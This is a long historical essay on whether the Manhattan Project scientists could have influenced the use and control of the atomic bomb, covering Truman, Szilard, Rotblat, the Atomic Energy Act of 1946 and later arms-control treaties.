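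Wellerstein also argues that Truman misunderstood the plan he let proceed. Truman's one real intervention before Hiroshima was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto. Stimson was determined to save the city and exaggerated how much it differed from Hiroshima, so Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city. When he told the public the bomb had fallen on a military base, he probably believed this. He learned otherwise on 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way, and he did not know that a second bomb would be ready so soon.

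On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman halted further atomic bombings and ordered that only he could authorize more. He told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids". Wellerstein considers this Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb.

Other accounts still put Truman at the centre. American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision* stresses that, as commander in chief, he had a duty to the men under him that later critics did not share. Truman also presented himself as the man who decided. Clark Clifford recalled him saying that he had considered a demonstration and rejected it, which does not fit well with the view that he merely let events run.

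The evidence for Wellerstein's view is suggestive but indirect. Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) points out that Wellerstein reinterpreted papers historians had often cited. He relies partly on Stimson's notes for his briefings of Truman, which do not indicate that Stimson told him civilians would die, and on a sample announcement that named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". Stimson may have said things that are not in his notes. Truman could also have guessed that a bomb of that size would kill civilians near any base, and he may have preferred not to ask about it.

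A later private remark gives the argument more support. At a secret meeting in July 1948, when military leaders were pressing for access to atomic bombs, he told them that the bomb was not a military weapon and that "it is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He had no public to impress there, so his horror was probably sincere, though the remark doesn't show when it began.

### What a petition could have changed

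If Wellerstein is right, Szilard's petition asked Truman to reconsider a decision that he did not think of himself as making, and faster delivery would not have solved that problem. No meeting was scheduled at which he would approve or reject the bombing, so the petition could not simply serve as another argument for one side. Someone would have had to persuade him to open the question, against the advice of Stimson, Byrnes and his generals, while he was at Potsdam.

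If Wellerstein's account is right, the petition also could have been more useful, because Truman may have lacked information that the signers took for granted. Szilard's first version would have supplied it in a passage on the annihilation of cities, but he cut that passage. The final version still warned about the danger to American cities, which might have led an attentive reader to ask what the bomb would do to a Japanese one.

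Truman's order of 10 August stopped the atomic bombing, which shows that he could control the process. He could have given the order a week earlier.

Even a fully informed Truman could have felt bad about the target and let the attack on Hiroshima go ahead, for the reason that American Heritage gives. He had no offer from Japan at that point, and a delay might have meant more American deaths. By 10 August he had more reason to wait, because Japan had just offered to surrender if the emperor kept his position. The order also had little immediate effect, since the schedule that Harrison had sent to Potsdam in July put the next plutonium bomb at about 24 August.

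Advisers seem to have had more room to change how the Army used the bomb than whether it did. Stimson had to go to Truman to save Kyoto, but he asked only for a different target. A rule that each bomb needed its own order from the President would have been a similarly modest request, and Truman imposed that rule himself the day after the Nagasaki bombing. The Chicago poll suggests that many scientists would have supported a pause after the first bomb. None of the petitions asked for such a pause, because the scientists who signed them were trying to influence the first use.

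### Whether small changes could have altered the result

Much of the disagreement is about whether a modest difference in timing or people would have changed what happened. Those who stress rivalry and momentum think that even if Roosevelt had spoken to Stalin in 1944, or someone had told Truman in July 1945 exactly what Hiroshima was, events would soon have returned to the same course.

How much anyone could have changed probably depends on the outcome. A working system of international control needed many things to go right for years, in two governments that distrusted each other, so a small change in 1946 would not have rescued it. The first use of the bomb was also hard to prevent, because almost everyone with power wanted it, for several reasons. But the second use came just three days later because of a standing order and decisions by officers in the Pacific, and a single instruction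 from Truman could have delayed it.

Individuals may have mattered more than the word "overdetermined" suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe cited the historian Vladislav Zubok, who speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. They put this among the radically different circumstances that control would have required. But an ageing leader's death is not a remote possibility, and Roosevelt had died in office that April. A rivalry that one leader's death could have eased was less fixed than it looked from outside, even if no adviser could have arranged the change.

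New documents could shift these judgements. Soviet papers from 1944 and early 1945 might show what Stalin expected his allies to tell him about the bomb, and whether he or Molotov had considered how to respond to an offer. Figures for the money and people in the Soviet programme before and after August 1945 would show how much the bombing of Hiroshima changed the programme. A record of Stimson or Byrnes describing Hiroshima's population to Truman before the attack would seriously weaken Wellerstein's account.

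Even a complete archive would not resolve the main uncertainty, because the events affected one another. If Roosevelt had confided in Stalin, Stalin might have behaved differently in Poland, or he might have started his crash programme a year earlier. If the United States had not bombed Hiroshima, Stalin might have given his physicists less support, although the Franck committee expected even a demonstration of the bomb to start an arms race. Historians can compare what each leader said with what he did, but they cannot observe what he would have done if earlier events had gone differently.

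## Third explanation: the scientists were late, divided and inexperienced in politics

Other critics think rivalry and momentum left the scientists some influence, which they wasted. *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a Times Higher Education review of a biography of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, opens with the remark that when scientists attempt international politics "it usually ends in tears". Critics charge that the atomic scientists began too late, disagreed in front of the officials they wanted to persuade, and did not understand politicians.

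Bohr was not late, since he met Roosevelt almost a year before Hiroshima. But the laboratory scientists had hardly any organised debate about using the bomb before 1945.

### Why dissent began in Chicago

The Met Lab had largely solved its main problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was still racing to assemble the bombs. Byers uses this difference to explain why scientists in Chicago began to discuss postwar atomic energy.

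The talk became a formal study after Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, proposed one to Compton that July. His committee delivered its "Prospectus on Nucleonics", known as the Jeffries Report, on 18 November. Historians of the scientists' movement have usually read it as an early version of the case for international control. Eilbert's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Nucleonics* (2025), shows that the committee also cared about who would run nuclear research in peacetime. Some of the academics resented compartmentalisation, and some of the staff suspected the project's industrial contractors of wanting a monopoly. So political discussion in Chicago grew partly out of the scientists' worries about their own profession. Franck's committee, which took up the bombing of Japan, did not form until the following June.

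Secrecy also kept scientists with the same concerns apart. John Simpson, a young Met Lab physicist, recalled not knowing that Franck, Szilard and other senior colleagues were already exploring the bomb's consequences. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. According to Byers, they held seminars anyway and later joined the senior group.

Chicago's prominence may be partly due to which papers survive. Eilbert notes that the university keeps rich collections from its wartime scientists, and that Alice Kimball Smith, an early historian of the movement, had been an editor of the movement's journal. Some scientists at Oak Ridge also dissented, but nothing comparable came out of Los Alamos.

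### Rotblat and Wilson at Los Alamos

Los Alamos entered its hardest period just as fear of a German bomb was fading. The physicist Robert Wilson recalled in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that the laboratory reorganised in August 1944 because plutonium atoms turned out to split spontaneously at a high rate. This ruled out the simplest design for a plutonium bomb, and a new division had to develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium. Richard Feynman, who worked there, later told the BBC that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

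Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, taken from a 1985 essay, he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Talks with Bohr deepened his worry about an arms race. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him explaining that he stayed for the rest of the year because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. When he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

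Rotblat's departure had no political effect, because the Army kept his reason secret. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could easily show that agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to explain why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later became a whistleblower, wrote that the Army threatened to deport Rotblat, though Rotblat did not mention this. Rotblat seems to have told the story publicly only in 1985, and his biographer Andrew Brown has discussed other possible reasons for his leaving.

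According to Rotblat, the colleagues who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the Trinity test, which left only three weeks before Hiroshima. Others expected the bomb to save American lives, or feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide. These are one man's impressions, but they suggest that free discussion would not have produced a united protest.

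Wilson did organise a discussion. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he placed it between January and April 1945. He put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but came when Wilson went ahead. About twenty people met in the cyclotron building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten.

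Oppenheimer dominated the meeting. He pointed out that the United Nations would soon hold its founding conference in San Francisco, and asked whether the delegates should organise the peace without knowing about the bomb. The group thought they should not. They also feared that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically, so they agreed to finish it and demonstrate it. Bohr, whom Wilson called almost the conscience of the project, wanted governments to discuss the bomb before it existed. Oppenheimer used a similar concern as a reason to keep building. The conference opened in April and ended before the first test.

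Wilson also went to Chicago about once a month as a courier, and nobody prohibited him from passing on political discussion along with the technical news. He came to favour a demonstration, perhaps because of what he heard there, but he did not know that the Chicago scientists had formally proposed one. The two laboratories could have used his visits to prepare a joint appeal, but apparently nobody tried.

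### When the Allies learned there was no German bomb

Fear of Germany was reasonable at first. German scientists had discovered fission, and until 1942 the German and American programmes were in similar positions. In June 1942 Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence on the German work, and the warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

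That same month, according to Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a large bomb programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the raw materials and labour elsewhere. German physicists continued with modest research on reactors. The Allies found this out gradually:

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
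|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere | The Manhattan Project's intelligence staff |
| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German weapon is unlikely, but refuses to treat this as final | Field Marshal Dill, Britain's senior officer in Washington |
| June 1944 | Stimson describes the race with Germany in the past tense | Leaders of Congress |
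| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission searching captured laboratories, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon | Groves |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies seize the German scientists and materials | Groves, who now has no remaining doubt |

Working scientists seem to have heard informally that intelligence officers saw no German bomb project. By Ellsberg's account, Rotblat heard it from a British colleague. The officers could not prove that no project existed, which was a real difficulty for Groves. But the uncertainty also suited him, because it justified continuing work on the American bomb.

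Officials relied less than the scientists did on the German threat as a reason to build the bomb. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee already favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves told the Under Secretary of War that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue the work. He added that giving up would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised it.

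### Belfield on the mistaken race

Haydn Belfield, who wrote his essay as a warning to AI researchers, argues that the scientists helped to start a race against Germany when Germany had no serious bomb programme. In his view, the main effect of their advocacy was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade, since the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year and would have been harder to justify in peacetime. He speculates that international control might have had much better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. He compares the case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles, but a new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four.

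The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit support his claim that scientists were crucial to the American decision. The estimate of a decade is much more speculative. Physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939, and the Soviet Union might have built the first bomb if the American project had been slower.

Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew. One reader replied that he should give this point more weight, because a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs was possible in 1942. Another objected that Belfield drew his lessons from two cases of overestimating an enemy, although the Americans also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Belfield answered that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to establish a general pattern.

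The scientists' actions after they learned the truth are harder to defend. Belfield thinks they gave up their power too easily in 1945, because the project needed their work and they could have threatened to leave. But the scientists who had time to object were mostly in Chicago and had already finished most of what the Army needed from them. At Los Alamos, where a walkout could have delayed the bomb, people were busy and many wanted to see it work.

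### Disagreement among the experts

Officials could choose which eminent scientists to follow, and the Interim Committee followed its own Scientific Panel rather than Franck's committee. In his letter introducing the Franck Report, Compton had assured Stimson that the panel would consider the matter and report within a few days, which gave Stimson a reason to wait for the more senior scientists. Byers believes Compton meant to blunt the report's effect.

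The scientists wanted different things, so agreeing on tactics would not have united them. Compton thought the United States should keep atomic weapons away from totalitarian governments, and in 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs. He would have had to abandon his politics to support Franck. Soon after the war the scientists split again, over the War Department's May–Johnson bill on atomic research. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass it quickly, while younger scientists feared that it would subject even university research to military secrecy, according to von Hippel.

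The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 is usually cited as evidence that unity would not have helped, since the advisers who met that October all opposed a crash programme and still lost. It is an imperfect test, because scientists outside that group, including Teller and Lawrence, supported the programme. But any large profession will probably contain a few dissenters, so a president who wants different advice can usually find it.

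Belfield noted that several prominent opponents of the hydrogen bomb continued to take part in the programme after they lost. Ellsberg thought that only his own father, a factory designer, had left it in protest, and his father kept the reason to himself.

### Manner and choice of channel

Some of the scientists also underestimated how biased they looked to other people. In September 1944 the physicist Lothar Nordheim predicted in a paper for the Jeffries committee that political and commercial interests would press their claims after the war. "The only group with real information and no direct bias will be scientists," he wrote. He then recommended generous government funding for basic research and an end to its compartmentalisation, which a politician might reasonably have seen as scientists pressing their own interests.

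Szilard went to see Byrnes with similar confidence and annoyed him. On the way out, he told his companions that the world would be better off if Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist, and Szilard had been born in America and become secretary of state.

Bohr, who was far more modest, offended Churchill even more. Von Hippel reports that Bohr's suggestion to use contacts between Western and Soviet scientists particularly angered Churchill, who told his scientific adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr might have avoided some suspicion by leaving out that suggestion and working through Stimson. But he would still have been asking Churchill to confide in Stalin, and even Stimson, despite his political experience, later failed with a similar request.

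### What better conduct could have achieved

Much of the delay was due to secrecy. The Army restricted meetings and silenced Rotblat, and scientists could not look for allies in Congress or the press. After the war, von Hippel recounts, younger scientists set up an office in Washington within a month of sending their first representatives. They had no more political experience than before, so the secrecy rules had probably held them back more than their lack of skill had.

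The excuse is only partial, though. Wilson held his meeting despite Oppenheimer's warning, and the Chicago seminars continued despite the Army's opposition. If Teller's later account is right, Oppenheimer kept Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos by persuasion, without needing an order.

The scientists' best missed opportunity was probably at Los Alamos in early 1945. The people at Wilson's meeting could have written down their view that someone should demonstrate the bomb before governments settled the peace, and asked Oppenheimer to take the statement to Washington. The Interim Committee would then have had the views of people building the bomb before it first discussed how to use it. Some of them may have meant any dramatic use by "demonstrate", including an attack, but writing a statement would have forced them to agree on what they meant.

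Threatening to stop work would have been a stronger move, but a much riskier one in wartime. A few resignations among the implosion specialists might have delayed the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but would have made little difference to the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, which did not use implosion.

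## The case that the scientists succeeded later

All three explanations assume that the scientists failed, and some writers think this comes from ending the story in 1946. Gronlund (2023) accepts in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* that none of the early efforts worked, but argues that scientists later did much to limit nuclear testing and missile defence. Von Hippel makes a similar case. Both are physicists who took part in some of the campaigns they describe, so they may credit scientists with decisions that governments would have made anyway.

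### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

The scientists won their first political fight within a year of Hiroshima. Two War Department lawyers had drafted an atomic energy bill for the Interim Committee, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support. Under the bill, part-time commissioners would have overseen a powerful administrator and deputy, both of whom could be military officers. According to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021), breaking the bill's secrecy rules could have brought ten years in prison.

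May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves, Bush and Conant spoke for the bill. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon protested at the haste and went to Washington to lobby Congress.

The Army had unintentionally helped the scientists to organise by gathering them at a few large sites, where they got to know one another. They now debated the bill by telegram and telephone. Los Alamos was the most divided site because Oppenheimer supported the bill, but by the end of October all four main sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. In November the scientists founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. The federation's *Our History* puts its membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948.

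The scientists also found allies who represented many more voters. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* names the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, among them. The pressure forced May to hold a second hearing on 18 October, where Szilard testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that the House committee began to overhaul the bill after a flood of protests from scientists, some of whom talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

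Arthur Vandenberg had held up the bill in the Senate. Truman's aide John Snyder then advised the President that it neglected peaceful research, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, became chairman of a special committee on atomic energy, with Condon as its scientific adviser. The committee's members spent weeks learning nuclear physics, and McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December.

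### What the scientists won and lost in 1946

McMahon's bill became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. The Act put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission and made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country. It also created the General Advisory Committee, through which Oppenheimer and his colleagues later advised on the hydrogen bomb.

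According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves had opposed the bill partly because it gave civilians custody of the weapons themselves. Because of this provision, military leaders had to ask Truman when they wanted access to atomic bombs in July 1948.

The military did regain some influence. The final Act gave it a liaison committee, which could take disputes with the Commission to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and through them to the President. The Act also required a military officer to head the Commission's Division of Military Application.

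The scientists largely lost on secrecy. McMahon's original bill had encouraged the spread of scientific information. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, conservatives in Congress rewrote the bill's section on information. They changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a category called restricted data. Unless the government released it, all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons was now secret from the moment it existed, no matter how someone had obtained it.

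The same rules ended the exchange of atomic information with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill full collaboration after the war, and the senators who passed the Act had never seen the agreements. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that he would not have proposed the law if he had known about them. Shut out, the British built their own bomb. Congress allowed limited exceptions in *Public Law 235* (1951) and restored weapons cooperation with Britain in 1958.

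The scientists probably stopped the May–Johnson bill. It had the support of the President, Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer, and May was trying to rush it through, so it might well have passed that autumn without the protests from the laboratories. Vandenberg's delay also helped by giving the scientists time. They had less influence on the law passed in its place, since one spy scandal undid much of what they had gained on the control of information. McMahon had also oversimplified the contest by calling it a choice between military and civilian control, although the rejected bill had provided for civilian commissioners too.

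Many of the scientists who succeeded in this campaign had failed a few months earlier, which weakens the charge that they were simply bad at politics. In July 1945 they could not speak in public and had to reach one man through his subordinates. By October the bomb was no longer secret, hundreds of legislators had a vote, and the parties had not yet taken sides. The scientists were also asking for something Congress could grant without Stalin's agreement. But von Hippel writes that their influence faded quickly as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching.

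### Adler's account of arms control

Some scientists kept working on nuclear policy, mostly out of public view. In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) credits them and their colleagues with much of the thinking behind nuclear arms control. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt.

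The members included physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories and economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. They thought nuclear weapons were useful only to deter an attack. If each side could retaliate after a first strike, neither would gain by starting a war, so both had an interest in keeping their forces stable. Other strategists thought a nuclear war could be fought and won, and many military officers found the arms controllers' ideas odd.

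Adler argues that the ideas spread in stages. American experts developed them, the American government chose them as its basis for negotiation, Soviet officials came to accept them, and they became part of the 1972 missile defence treaty. He thinks theory mattered so much because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on experts' models to understand what such a war would be like and how to avoid it.

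The community had good access to the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee, set up in 1957. Its members included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Isidor Rabi, who had signed the minority opinion against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Another member, Jerome Wiesner, had recently directed the staff of a government study of how to defend the country, which convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war.

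Szilard stayed outside both RAND and the government, but Adler thinks he influenced people who in turn influenced decisions. Szilard had predicted a nuclear stalemate about ten years before arms control became fashionable. He was also one of the first to oppose missile defence, and he called for a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. His indirect influence is plausible, because he knew so many people and talked constantly, but it is hard to prove, since others who saw the same weapons could have reached the same conclusions independently.

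Even if Adler is right, the scientists succeeded partly because arms control was a much smaller goal than the one they had pursued in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal board wanted to take atomic weapons away from every nation, while the arms controllers accepted that both powers would keep them. Some scientists who favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure.

### Pugwash and the Soviet scientists

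Bohr had suggested in 1944 that scientists who trusted one another might prepare the way for governments, an idea that infuriated Churchill. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Einstein endorsed it shortly before he died, and Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, helped find other signatories. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the Pugwash Conferences made Bohr's idea a regular practice.

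The participants spoke for themselves, so they could discuss ideas their governments had not approved, but some also advised those governments. In 1964 a smaller group of American and Soviet scientists began meeting separately. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, organised the meetings with Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

These meetings let Soviet scientists hear American arguments, but they did not necessarily accept them. According to a study that Adler cites, Western experts at an official 1958 conference in Geneva on surprise attack had often expected to convince the other side by logic. Governments continued to disagree about inspection for years afterwards.

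### The test ban of 1963

Nuclear testing became a public issue after March 1954, when the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. The wind carried fallout over an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat. The American government concealed the harm to the islanders, but the boat sailed home with its crew badly ill, and one of them died.

Scientists then showed that the danger extended beyond the Pacific. Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released. In St. Louis, a community project collected 320,000 baby teeth and found strontium-90, a radioactive fission product that the body takes up much like calcium. The chemist Linus Pauling began a petition against testing in 1957, and about 11,000 scientists signed it within months.

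None of this stopped the tests. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that most of the large tests planned were unnecessary. According to Sakharov, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war.

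The crisis probably explains the timing, and the scientists' findings help explain what the two leaders agreed to ban. The treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, which dealt with the fallout that had frightened the public but left both countries free to develop new weapons. Pauling's campaign had called for a complete ban, but that would have required inspectors to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government would not accept as many visits as the United States demanded.

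Scientists had a clearer effect on that problem in the 1980s. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to measure them. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant seismic stations, while the United States insisted on lowering a cable into the ground next to the bomb. In 1986 the physicist Thomas Cochran and a team of American seismologists set up a monitoring station near the main Soviet test site, with the help of Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Two years later the governments tried both methods on a test in each country. The seismic method worked, and the governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

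Gronlund says it is no overstatement that a few scientists were responsible for ratification. That gives too little credit to Gorbachev, who had already stopped Soviet testing on his own initiative in August 1985 and let the Americans in. But he could not have settled the technical dispute by himself. (Von Hippel, one of the scientists Gronlund credits, also describes the events without claiming that much.)

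### The missile defence treaty of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the best test of Adler's account. Its central idea, that a country should agree not to defend itself, is counterintuitive. American scientists had argued since the early 1960s that missile defences would worsen an arms race, because a rival would build enough extra missiles to get through. If both sides wanted fewer missiles, they would have to limit defences as well.

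Soviet scientists did not accept this at first, and the Soviet Union had begun to place interceptors around Moscow in 1962. Millionshchikov's group discussed the argument repeatedly. In the United States, the argument had little effect on President Lyndon Johnson, who decided in 1967 to build a missile defence system against the advice of his science advisers. They warned him that the Soviet Union could easily defeat it and would build more weapons in response. Johnson was under pressure from Richard Nixon, who claimed that the Soviets were ahead.

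In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, took the argument to the public in *Scientific American*, explaining how an attacker could confuse the system's radars with decoys and other tricks. Voters took an interest mainly because the Army had decided to put most of the interceptors near large cities. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and people in the suburbs feared an accident.

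Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, gave local opponents fact sheets and talks. When Defense Department officials came to explain the project, they met an angry and well-informed audience. Similar protests broke out elsewhere, and members of Congress began to study Bethe and Garwin's objections.

Von Hippel explains that the new Nixon administration moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system. Gronlund mistakenly writes that the opposition got it cancelled in March 1969. The scientists testified at Senate hearings, and the administration won the money for the first two sites only because Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. Nixon's officials then decided to trade the system away in negotiations with Moscow.

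The 1972 treaty, as amended by a 1974 protocol, allowed each country one site with 100 interceptors. That was far too few to stop an attack, since each country was on its way to having 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles. An accompanying 1972 agreement only froze the number of missile launchers. Gronlund says it reduced offensive weapons to 6,000 on each side, but that limit came from a 1991 treaty.

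At several points in this chain, politicians acted for reasons that had little to do with the experts. In 1967 Johnson overruled advisers who made much the same argument that Bethe and Garwin later made in public. Suburban protest made the argument useful to Congress, and the close Senate vote gave Nixon a reason to bargain. But the protesters only wanted the warheads out of their neighbourhoods, which Nixon could arrange without a treaty. Scientists supplied the reason to oppose the system anywhere and to limit defences on both sides.

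The evidence from Moscow is thinner. Shortly before he died in 1972, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy of Sciences that credited the ABM Treaty and other agreements to the informal talks. He had helped run the talks, so he had an interest in their success, and a report to the Academy would not necessarily show what Soviet leaders thought. Those leaders might also have signed the treaty because they expected the Americans to win a race in defensive technology.

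Adler's opponents in political science would attribute the treaty to the balance of power. By 1972 each side could destroy the other, so both had an interest in avoiding an expensive race that neither could win. This explains why they wanted some agreement, but not why they chose to limit defences. A government that feels vulnerable could just as easily build more interceptors, as both had been doing in the 1960s. The experts' theory seems to have changed what the two governments thought was in their interest, and this is the strongest part of Adler's case.

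### International safeguards

The original plan for international control also influenced later policy. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants and checks their records of nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made these checks, known as safeguards, compulsory for its members without nuclear weapons.

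Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority. Their goals are similar, but their methods are almost opposite. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted an international body to own the dangerous plants because they thought inspecting nationally owned plants would fail. The IAEA inspects nationally owned plants, which is closer to the Franck committee's idea of accounting for every pound of uranium.

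Scientists helped make inspection work. In the mid-1960s the physicist Bob Keepin, who had worked at the IAEA, started a programme at Los Alamos to develop instruments that could measure nuclear material without damaging it. IAEA inspectors still train there. Satellites, seismic stations and air sampling later made it possible to monitor a country from outside its borders, which reduced the need for the intrusive visits that Stalin and his successors had refused.

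The results have been mixed. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that used peaceful nuclear assistance in developing weapons, which is roughly what the board had predicted would happen if nations ran their own plants. Eisenhower's plan also suited American interests, and he had set disarmament aside. The scientists can therefore take credit for the idea of monitoring civilian nuclear material, but the part of their plan meant to remove the danger was dropped.

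### The norm against nuclear use

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The political scientist John Mark Hansen says in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that the regime the atomic scientists fostered helped bring this about. He does not say how, and there are several other explanations.

Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation for nuclear restraint, but it cannot explain American restraint before August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. In those years the country had few bombs and no major war in which to use them. Truman had also turned against the weapon by 10 August 1945, when he halted further atomic attacks, but no evidence connects that order to anything a scientist told him. Eisenhower later dismissed nuclear war, saying there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the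 streets. Experts' estimates of the damage may have contributed to that view, but he could have reached much the same view from photographs of Hiroshima.

Compton argued in June 1945 that people would take the bomb seriously only if they saw it used. If he was right, the norm may owe more to the attack on Hiroshima than to the scientists who tried to prevent it. That would not justify the attack, since nobody can know whether a demonstration would have had a similar effect. But this possibility makes the norm the weakest of the later successes that people claim for the scientists.

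The norm is also narrower than what Oppenheimer wanted, which was for countries to give up their bombs entirely. According to Summerscales, he hoped nuclear weapons would follow poison gas, which the Geneva Protocol had banned from war in 1925. But the protocol let countries keep their gas, and most kept it without using it in the Second World War. The outcome for nuclear weapons looks more like the rule for gas, on a much larger scale, with well over 50,000 nuclear weapons in the world by the mid-1980s.

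### Whether restraint only came when it suited both powers

A sceptic can explain much of this record without giving the scientists a large role. By 1963 both powers could continue testing underground. In 1972 they gave up defences that did not work very well. They avoided nuclear war because it would have destroyed them. On this view, scientists wrote the technical terms of bargains that leaders already wanted, and lost whenever leaders wanted something else.

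The later history of missile defence partly supports the sceptic. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence based partly on lasers and interceptors in space. About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers signed a pledge, which Gronlund helped to document, to refuse money from the programme, and in 1987 the American Physical Society published a critical study of the lasers. President Bill Clinton cancelled the programme in 1993, but the collapse of the Soviet Union had given him another good reason to do so.

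In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a report showing how an attacker could defeat a new ground-based missile defense system. Clinton postponed deployment five months later and mentioned this weakness. President George W. Bush heard the same objections, and the technical case had hardly changed, but he withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 so that he could build the system.

The sceptic is right that scientists rarely decided when an agreement would happen. But "it suited both powers" is only a partial explanation, because what suits a government depends partly on what it believes. The Soviet Union stopped objecting to limits on defence, and the United States stopped objecting to seismic measurement, after scientists had answered particular doubts. Both changes also needed leaders who were willing to listen.

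### What is still in force in 2026

If the scientists' later influence produced durable outcomes, some of the agreements should have survived the Cold War. The record is uneven.

| Law or treaty | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Civilian control and secrecy at home | Amended many times; civilian agencies replaced the Commission in 1975 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Bans all but underground tests | No end date, and no known American or Russian withdrawal |
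| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Limits the spread of weapons and requires safeguards | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Limits missile defence | Ended after the United States withdrew in 2002 |
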